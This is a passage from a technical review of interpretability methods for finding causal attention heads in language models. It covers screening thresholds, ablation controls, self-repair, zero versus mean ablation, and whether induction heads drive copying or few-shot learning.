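Xu later tried thresholds of 2, 10, 30, 50 and 100 on three larger models. In OLMo 1B, ablating the two heads above 100 lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 per cent, and ablating more heads made little difference. In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 selected the same four heads, and ablating them lowered accuracy from 4.8 per cent to zero. In Pythia 1B, accuracy kept falling as the threshold dropped from 50 to 10. It was 0.25 per cent after ablating the three heads above 50, 0.05 per cent after ablating the six above 30, and zero after ablating the eleven above 10.

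A plateau like OLMoE's is reassuring because the candidate circuit does not depend on the exact threshold. Without a plateau, lowering the threshold until ablation reduces accuracy to zero is a poor rule. It lets in heads that contribute nothing, because ablating them along with the others rarely restores the right answers. Also, once a researcher has chosen the threshold by its effect on accuracy, the same effect on the same prompts is no longer independent evidence for the circuit.

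The alternative is to estimate the selectivity a head would reach by chance. Xu replaces the true target with a random position, measures selectivity again, and repeats this 500 times per model. In the final version of Pythia 1B, 99 per cent of these null values were below 1.98. With the true target, 33 of the 128 heads exceeded that level, compared with about one expected by chance. So about a quarter of the heads attend to B more than they would to an arbitrary token, although only three reach a selectivity of 50.

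Xu uses this null to set a loose filter at a selectivity of 2, intended to miss as few useful heads as possible before ablation. It keeps between 21 and 38 per cent of heads across five models. Xu notes that it keeps every head with a selectivity of at least 10, but so would any threshold below 10. Xu also says that 2 is above the 99th percentile of the null in every model, which conflicts with the figures for OLMo 1B. Only 4.7 per cent of that model's heads exceed the percentile, while at least 21 per cent exceed 2, so the percentile must be higher than 2.

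The null distribution also has a long tail. Xu repeated the procedure at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, but the largest null value ranged from 7 to 767. At the end of training it was 482, while the model's best induction head scored 182. Xu attributes the large values to heads that put nearly all their attention on one position, which the random target occasionally lands on.

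Long tails also make it risky to set a threshold from a mean and a standard deviation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) scores each of the 784 heads of Qwen-7B by how well it separates two classes of examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best head scored 0.840 but failed its threshold of 0.924, which was the mean plus two standard deviations of that head's scores with shuffled labels. A second threshold was the 95th percentile of the highest scores from each shuffle, taken across all heads. It accounts for the number of heads tested, so it should be harder to pass, but it was only 0.821 and twelve heads passed. A few extreme shuffles had inflated the standard deviations used in the first method.

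Percentiles are safer, but a null based on random targets can't identify false positives. It estimates how often a head would attend to B by chance, whereas false positives attend to B consistently but contribute nothing to the answer.

### How many of the passing heads are causal

Even an accurate screen can return mostly false positives, because few heads take part in any one task. Suppose a hypothetical model has 256 heads, of which 5 contribute to the task, and the screen passes 80 per cent of those 5 and 5 per cent of the rest. It would then list about 17 heads, of which about 13 would be false positives.

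| | Number of heads | Pass the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to the task | 5 | 4 |
| Do not contribute | 251 | 12.6 |
| Total | 256 | 16.6 |

Only 4 of about 17 passing heads are causal, or 24 per cent. In general, with n heads, c of them causal, a detection rate d and a false-pass rate f,

causal share of the list = dc / (dc + f(n − c))

Because n − c is so much larger than c, the false-pass rate has the most influence on the share of passing heads that are causal. If a stricter threshold cut the false-pass rate to 1 per cent and lowered detection to 60 per cent, about 5.5 heads would pass, and 3 of them would be causal. That share, 54 per cent, would be an improvement, but the screen would miss two of the five causal heads. A researcher can learn the false-pass rate only by ablating heads that pass.

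*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) gives a real example, from 192 heads of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Ablation on four tasks identified five heads that were each among the two most important for at least one task. A screen for copying attention, with a cut-off at 1.5 times the average score, passed four of these five heads (80 per cent, as in the invented example). The fifth ranked 114th. The screen also passed 34 of the other 187 heads (18 per cent), for a total of 38. Some of those 34 may contribute less to the tasks, since the five are only the top heads for each task.

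The pattern is still informative. Four heads drawn at random would all be among the 38 in about one of 750 draws, or about one of 75 after allowing for a choice among three patterns and three cut-offs.

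## Testing the candidates by ablation, and how the test itself can err

Ablation tests the candidates more directly than the screen does, but it can make unimportant heads look essential and useful heads look like false positives.

### The test and its controls

Xu first ablates all the candidates together, because heads that do the same job, like the four in the secret-code model, can compensate for one another when only one is ablated. Ablating the candidates one at a time then shows which contribute. The group effect can be large even if some heads do nothing or make the model worse. Xu found heads that made the model worse among the candidates for variable binding.

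Removing almost any part of a model hurts its performance somewhat, so a drop after ablating a candidate means little without a comparison. Each comparison tests a different alternative explanation for the drop.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Matched-random control: the same number of other heads from the same layers | Any heads in these layers would have done as much damage |
| Random heads from the whole model | Removing any few heads does this much damage |
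| Upper bound: all heads in the candidates' layers | Most of these layers' contribution comes from heads outside the list |
| Prompts that played no part in choosing the heads | The heads seemed important only because of chance features of the first prompts |
| A different task | The heads matter to everything the model does |

The upper bound, from ablating every head in a layer, is hard to interpret because on its own it can't distinguish heads that duplicate others' work from heads that do almost nothing. In OLMo 1B, Xu ablated five first-layer heads whose attention tended to sharpen on the same induction prompts. The model's loss rose by 1.85, slightly more than the 1.78 from ablating all sixteen heads in the layer. Xu concludes that the other eleven heads either contribute almost nothing or duplicate the work of the five. Ablating random sets of five heads from the same layer raised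 the loss by 0.60 on average, which favours duplication, though the sets varied widely.

Doing more damage than random heads when ablated doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, using 1,000 prompts per task, and measured accuracy on 200 new ones. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits for circuits found with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more for those found with relevance patching. The circuits overlap mostly in their MLPs, so the result gives less reason to doubt short lists of attention heads.

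### Removing the right head

These controls don't help if the code fails to remove the intended head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang found such an error in existing ablation code and measured its consequences.

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer computes 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives 768 new numbers to add to the residual stream. Each new number can depend on all 12 heads. The faulty code zeroed a block of 64 of these new numbers, rather than the 64 computed by one head. Both lists have the same length, so the code ran without an error message.

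Suppose a layer had only two heads, with outputs 3 and 2, and the matrix turned them into their sum and difference, (5, 1). The correct way to remove the first head is to replace the 3 with 0 before the multiplication, which gives (2, −2). Zeroing the first number after the multiplication instead gives (0, 1), which removes only part of each head's output.

Huang ablated all 144 heads both ways. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the model should predict the fourth. Huang scored each head by how much ablating it lowered the log-probability of the correct word, measured in nats (natural-log units). A drop of 0.1 nats cuts a probability by about 10 per cent. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again did not overlap.

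Xu zeroes heads before the output matrix, so this error does not affect Xu's results. Huang's code automatically checks that the ablation zeroes the intended 64 numbers and leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

### Accuracy near its limits

Huang also tested GPT-2 small on simple additions, as a task unrelated to copying. The model got none of 200 right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 199 of 200 right on the copying task. Accuracy on that task can show a large loss of ability, but an ablation that cuts the right word's probability from 90 to 50 per cent may leave every answer unchanged.

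Log-probability can both rise and fall measurably on the additions and on copying. Its average was −7.44 nats for the additions, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700, and −0.83 nats for copying, equivalent to 44 per cent. Huang therefore used log-probability to choose and test heads.

Accuracy in Xu's induction tests is close to zero before ablation, so it has little room to fall. Ablating OLMoE's four candidates lowers accuracy from 4.8 per cent to zero, and ablating a matched-random set lowers it to 1.3 per cent. The candidates' effect is only 1.4 times the control's, but it could not have been larger, so the ratio does not show whether the candidates matter slightly more than their neighbours or far more.

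### How many control draws

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and then measured them on another 100. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers as the chosen heads.

| Heads | Average drop per head (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random, whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
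| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A drop of 0.412 nats means that the right word lost about a third of its probability. No random set came close. To turn such a comparison into a p-value, Huang counts the number k of the B random sets that do at least as well as the candidates:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding one counts the candidate set as one of the draws. If it were no different from the random sets, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 sets. With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

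The formula also gives the smallest p-value that a given number of draws can produce. The minimum is 1/6 for five draws and 1/11, or about 0.09, for ten, even if ablating the candidates destroys performance on the task and ablating the control sets has no effect. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 draws.

Xu drew five control sets in one paper and ten in another, and reported a different statistic in each. With five draws, Xu gives z-scores, which divide the gap between the candidates' effect and the average control effect by the standard deviation of the control effects. When there are only a few controls and they happen to have similar effects, the z-score can be very large. Xu attributes a z-score of 36 for OLMo 1B to controls that hardly varied. With ten draws, Xu divides the candidates' effect by the average control effect, which gives an unstable ratio when that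 average is close to zero. The ratio for OLMoE's name movers is 34 because their effect was 18 points and the average control effect was about half a point, although the control effects had a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

Huang's p-value of 0.001 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang selected the heads by their effect on the task. Those heads were bound to beat random heads on new prompts as long as effects are stable across sets of prompts. The effects were stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves. The same comparison would be more informative for a task-pattern screen, because a screen selects heads by their attention, which does not guarantee that they affect the task. Huang also averaged the effects of heads ablated one at a time and never ablated the five together. The 1,000 draws therefore took almost no extra compute,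 but this method cannot reveal heads that compensate for one another.

The chosen heads may not be specific to copying. Huang subtracted each set's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads, and removing them did about two thirds as much damage to addition as to copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did seem specific to copying, with a difference of 0.492 nats and p = 0.001.

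Three of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first layer. They can't be induction heads, which need information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so they may do general processing that copying requires. Huang claims only that removing them has an effect that is larger than that of the controls and recurs on new prompts.

### When the controls are unreliable

Xu usually compared the candidates with a single random set. In an appendix, Xu repeated one of these controls with eight more sets per model, matched to the heads with an induction selectivity of at least 10.

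| Model | Accuracy without ablation | First random set | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, ablating the first random set made the model nine times as accurate. Xu ablated parts of that set separately but could not find out why. Ablating the candidates lowered accuracy to zero, so the gap between candidates and control could have been anything from 0.65 to 36 points, depending on which random set Xu drew.

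Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect and considers one draw enough otherwise. But we can't tell from a single unremarkable value how much other draws would vary. The OLMoE control that lowered induction accuracy to 1.3 per cent may be an unlucky draw, since none of the sets in the table lowered it below 3.85 per cent, though all are at least as large as the control.

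Xu also reports the same control results for the induction candidates and the previous-token candidates: 4.40 per cent in Pythia 1B, 2.20 in OLMo 1B and 1.30 in OLMoE. The two groups differ in size and come from different layers, so separate controls would be unlikely to give identical results in all three models. Xu probably reused one set of results, which would leave at least one comparison without a matched control.

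Random sets are a particularly poor comparison when the candidates are in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing almost any five heads there can disrupt the whole model. Xu's successor candidates in OLMo 1B are all first-layer heads, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points. Ablating random sets from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Even heads with a real, specific role would be hard to distinguish from random ones when random ablations do so much damage and vary so widely.

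First-layer controls are not always this destructive. The one in the secret-code model left accuracy unchanged. Xu also measured loss on general text in that experiment, which is a more useful check because a large rise would mean that removing the heads had disrupted the whole model.

Drawing random heads from the whole model avoids the first-layer problem but makes the comparison easy to pass. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 6 per cent on average. Scores on seven other benchmarks changed by less than 3 per cent. Many sets of heads with some general importance would lower scores by more than this when ablated.

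### Self-repair

Removing a useful head sometimes does little damage because later components compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this compensation when they ablated whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads, using a million tokens of ordinary training text for Pythia 1B.

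Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by starting from a head's direct effect, the amount the head's output adds to the logit of the right token. If a head adds 0.5 and nothing else reacts, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has supplied the other 0.3 through self-repair. They found self-repair in many later heads of several models. It was rarely complete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

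Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows. For a head with direct effect D and a token with logit L,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · L − (S/S′) · D

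With L = 15, D = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale thus hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough.

Other repair comes from components that were offsetting the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

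Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains much more of self-repair. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons in steps, where a dose λ of 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

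contribution = b + γλ

For a component with b = 1 and γ = −3, the contribution is −2 in the normal model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though the change can look like a response to the loss. If it had switched on only after the loss, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. The line fitted 68 of the 81 components, and 52 of those had a negative slope. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

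The evidence is strongest for this true-or-false task. The researchers chose components that raise or lower words related to truth, so the share with negative slopes may not hold for other components. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

If repair is the release of existing opposition, it should eventually run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effects of removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia 410M one after another. Heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less and less, and by the tenth removal almost no suppression was left to release. Meanwhile, backup heads contributed more. Their contribution did not increase when the researchers cut only the direct route from the retrieval heads to the backups, so the backups must also react to changes that arrive by other routes.

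Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that backup heads are easy to miss. When they removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution to the answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

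Gong and colleagues also prove that no score taken from the intact model can always identify a backup. A head that does nothing until another head fails can have the same output, gradient and ablation effect as a head that never does anything. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for AtP*, the best of the scores from the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the method finds backups for particular heads. The method worked less well in 12 further tests on indirect objects and induction, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

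A researcher can recheck a suspected false positive the same way, by ablating it again after removing the other candidates. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair seldom invalidates a circuit, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when heavily repaired. Self-repair is more likely to cause errors in judging borderline heads. Rushing and Nanda also remark, without a systematic test, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, which would make ablation more trustworthy for induction than for indirect object identification.

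### Zero or mean

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the head's average output and the part that varies with the prompt, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Zero ablation therefore tests what happens without the head, and mean ablation tests whether the model needs the prompt-specific part of its output. Xu used zero ablation for induction and mean ablation for composed tasks, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable.

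Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how zeroing can go wrong. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for the true version of a statement and 3 for the false version, and 4 favours neither answer. Zero is on the "false" side of 4, four times as far from it as 3 is. Zeroing the neuron would therefore push the model strongly towards "false", making its answers worse on true statements and better on false ones. Averaged over both kinds, the neuron could look unimportant.

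*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) measured how closely ablation results on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small matched those of activation patching from the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, and 0.907 for the paper's own method, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms performance least.

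The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zero ablation of the five heads most important for GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score by 40.6 per cent, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3 per cent. Li and Subramani's conclusions also held when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation.

For one feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, whether there appears to be a circuit depends on whether an attention head's output is zeroed or replaced with its mean. The feature, extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that splits a model's activations into more interpretable parts), responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing one head in the layer cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, which on its own looks like strong evidence that the head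 drives the feature, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7 per cent. For another feature in the same layer, both methods indicated that a different head was responsible for about 30 per cent of the activation.

Mean ablation could make the first head look unimportant even if it matters, because the mean came from induction prompts only. If the head sends much the same signal whenever a token repeats, that mean includes the signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Using an average over ordinary text, where most tokens are not repeats, would remove most of the signal.

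## Induction heads: where the screen succeeds and where it misleads

Several research groups have ablated induction heads chosen by much the same screen, and they disagree about what those heads do, mostly because they measured different abilities. Some conclude that the heads drive in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text. Others find that removing the heads barely affects the ability to learn a task from examples.

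### Two scores and a large claim

Olsson and colleagues gave each head two scores. For the prefix-matching score, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged each token's attention to the tokens that had followed it in earlier copies. For the copying score, they calculated which logits the head's output directly raises and what share of the total increase goes to the token the head attends to. They rescaled this share to run from −1 to 1.

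The copying score makes this screen stricter than one based on attention alone. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which a screen that measures only attention would pass. But the copying score can be too strict, because it doesn't account for what later layers do with the head's output. One head that follows a sentence across English, French and German scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers finish the translation.

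"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In the larger models, this gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models normally develop neither, because they have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head. Changing the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads made the gap appear in one-layer models too. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the gap.

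From this evidence they argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They acknowledged that they had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and that other mechanisms might form in those models at the same time as induction heads. Another reason for doubt is that the gap probably doesn't measure how well a model picks up a task from a few examples. It is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, although large models are far better at doing so.

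### Copying repeated tokens

There is good evidence that the screen finds copying heads, though the most direct test is weaker than its percentages make it look. The table gives Xu's results at the selectivity threshold of 50 for three models with about a billion active parameters, as counts out of 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Heads ablated | Right answers before | After ablating the heads | After ablating random heads |
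|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

Xu concludes that a small induction circuit is causally necessary in every model. The Pythia 1B result supports this best, although other random sets in that model gave very different results. OLMo 1B originally answered only 20 prompts correctly, about 1 per cent of the total. Losing 19 of those answers is very unlikely to be chance, but the result covers only a small and perhaps unusual set of prompts.

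In OLMoE, ablating the random heads eliminated 70 of the 96 right answers. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in the same layers that help with induction. If so, the control understates how specific the four heads are, but the screen also missed heads that contribute to induction.

The starting accuracies are probably low because the prompts give the model only one matching token to use. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings and tested it on a repeated series of 25 random tokens. After 5,000 training steps, it predicted the last token of the repeat 93.7 per cent of the time. On prompts like these, accuracy could fall much further under ablation.

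Xu also checked OLMoE on ordinary web text, at positions where the next token had already occurred in the passage. Ablating the four heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. The accuracy ratio was only 1.4 on the synthetic prompts, so the web text is better evidence for this model. But Xu doesn't give the accuracies behind these ratios, and a very small effect from ablating random heads would inflate them. In Pythia 410M, ablating the screened heads also worsened predictions at such positions.

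The screen can also find the same heads after the training data changes. Xu followed the 124-million-parameter model as its training moved from one text collection to another, and the same five heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50 at the end of each phase. However, both collections are English web text, and the second phase was short.

### How much of a head's work is induction

A head that copies repeated tokens can also do other things. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, points out that random tokens remove every useful pattern except repetition. A head that responds to many kinds of context in ordinary text might therefore do induction on random tokens because it has nothing else to respond to.

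Two of GPT-2 small's name movers are in the top 10 per cent of heads on both the prefix-matching and the copying score. A researcher with only those scores would call them induction heads and not learn that they pick out "Mary" at the end of the sentence about Mary and John.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much of an induction head's effect the standard description explains. The description has three parts:

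- The head searches using only the current token.
- It compares that token with what a previous-token head has written at each earlier position.
- It copies only the token it finds there.

Redwood used a method called causal scrubbing. The researchers ran the model on one text. When an input was irrelevant according to the description, they replaced it with the corresponding input from another, randomly chosen text. If the description were complete, the replacements would not affect the model's predictions.

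The model had two layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers chose test positions by the current token, favouring tokens after which induction tends to help. Replacing all the input to the two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then kept only the inputs that were relevant according to the description, and measured how much of the 0.053 rise this removed.

| Part of the description tested | Share of the effect recovered |
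|---|---|
| What the head copies | 90% |
| What it compares the current token with | 79% |
| What it searches with | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The simple description leaves out most of the effect, mainly because it misdescribes how the heads search for a match. Adding the average influence of the other first-layer heads raised the share explained from 35 to 62 per cent. Letting the heads use the last three tokens raised it to 76 per cent, which suggests that they often match phrases rather than single tokens. Also correcting for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token raised it to 86 per cent.

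A simpler test from Redwood concerns only where the head reads, which is what a screen measures. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis describes replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a fixed rule, under which the head attends to the first token and to whatever followed an exact match of the current token. This recovered about 65 per cent of the head's effect on the loss, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 per cent. In both tests the screen had picked useful heads, since disabling them raised the loss. But even in a tiny model, a high induction score leaves a good part of a head's effect unexplained.

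### Matches that are not exact

Luger and colleagues found heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that match similar tokens. In a poem, one of these heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so the head is not matching an exact repetition.

To see what the head was matching, they split its attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features. The largest came from a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line, active at "gleam", paired with a feature for a line break after such a sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so it is looser only in which positions it attends to. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

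It is still unclear whether these heads are false negatives for the exact-match induction score, because Luger and colleagues examined the heads' attention and features but did not report ablating the heads.

Ablation supports a division between copying tokens and copying meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token-level induction heads from concept-level ones, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. They found that concept-level heads are responsible for translating single words, while token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. This strongly supports using the token-level screen to find verbatim copying, but it also suggests that tasks involving meaning can depend on other heads.

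### Learning a task from examples

In few-shot learning, a prompt shows several solved examples and then a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". The model can't copy this answer because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads on such tasks in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They chose induction heads by attention on repeated random tokens, and function-vector heads by causal effect. The function-vector score takes three steps:

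1. Average the head's output over correct prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, giving prompts such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:".
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average, and measure how much the probability of "Cairo" rises.

If ā is the average output, the score is

P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

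A head that raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.15. For the ablations, Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. This tested whether the function-vector heads were useful beyond the tasks used to select them.

The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

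Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, though less than removing function-vector heads. When they removed more heads, the damage from removing induction heads approached that from removing function-vector heads.

They repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads and took the next-highest induction heads instead. They applied the same rule in reverse when ablating function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage.

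### How the correlation misled earlier studies

Some earlier ablation studies, including one by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, found that removing induction heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy. The correlation between the scores can explain this drop even in a model whose top groups do not overlap.

Pythia 6.9B, for example, has 1,024 heads, so the top 2 per cent is about 20. A function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction has about 82 heads above it, so it is well outside that group. But a researcher who ablates the top 10 per cent by induction score removes 102 heads, including this one. If accuracy then falls, the researcher will blame the loss of induction for damage caused by removing the function-vector head.

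The comparison between the two kinds of head somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. This does not affect the comparison between induction heads and random heads, which shows that the induction screen mostly doesn't find causes of few-shot learning in large models.

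In the 70-million-parameter model, by contrast, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. That model has only 48 heads, so its top 2 per cent is a single head, which makes the comparison crude. Still, Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models, where induction heads are most likely to matter.

A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction, and they suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. An induction screen run early in training would therefore pick out some heads that later matter for few-shot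 learning, but as function-vector heads rather than induction heads.

### Training models to do more induction

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether extra training on induction makes a model better at few-shot learning. They trained four versions of a model at each of three sizes: 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. One version was trained on ordinary text alone. The other three also had snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, either in order, in reverse, or in a random choice of the two. At first, about half of the ordinary sequences came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero. At each size, all four versions used the same amount of compute.

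The paper's abstract reports that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but the detailed results show this only for the two smaller sizes. In those models, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network, and slightly more heads had a positive induction score (5 instead of 3, and 8 instead of 7). At a billion parameters the result reversed, with 12 heads with a positive score in the model trained on ordinary text and 6 in the best-performing version with snippets.

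In the smaller models, the induction attention pattern grew stronger without a clear gain on few-shot tasks, which supports the paper's title. In the largest models, induction activity and few-shot performance were harder to separate. The ordinary-text model had the most induction heads and also did best on 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer and compared the damage on those 19 tasks with that from ablating an equal number of random heads. Each cell below gives the percentage change in score after ablating induction heads, followed by the change after ablating random heads.

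| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both kinds | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Ablating the induction heads hurt performance more than ablating random heads in all 12 comparisons. Sabry and Belz stress that the largest drops came in the models trained on ordinary text. They infer that these models rely on a few essential induction heads, while the snippets produce redundant ones.

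That inference is shaky. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between induction heads and random heads is 10.4 points for ordinary text, 14.1 for repeated snippets and 12.5 for both kinds. Removing random heads also improved one model's score by 17 per cent, so the measurements must be noisy.

Sabry and Belz's results seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, but two differences between the ablations could explain this. First, Sabry and Belz ablated the top 2 per cent of heads in each layer, which meant one head from every layer because no layer in their models has more than 24. In the billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, this removed 30 heads, of which only 12 had a positive induction score. Second, they did not exclude function-vector heads, and their 19 tasks come from the collection that Yin and Steinhardt used to find such heads. Some of the damage may therefore have come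 from removing heads that matter for reasons other than induction.

### Why the loss measure favours induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tested how their ablations changed Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When removing one type of head, they again spared those that also scored highly as the other type. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The same induction heads looked important by this measure but unimportant for few-shot accuracy.

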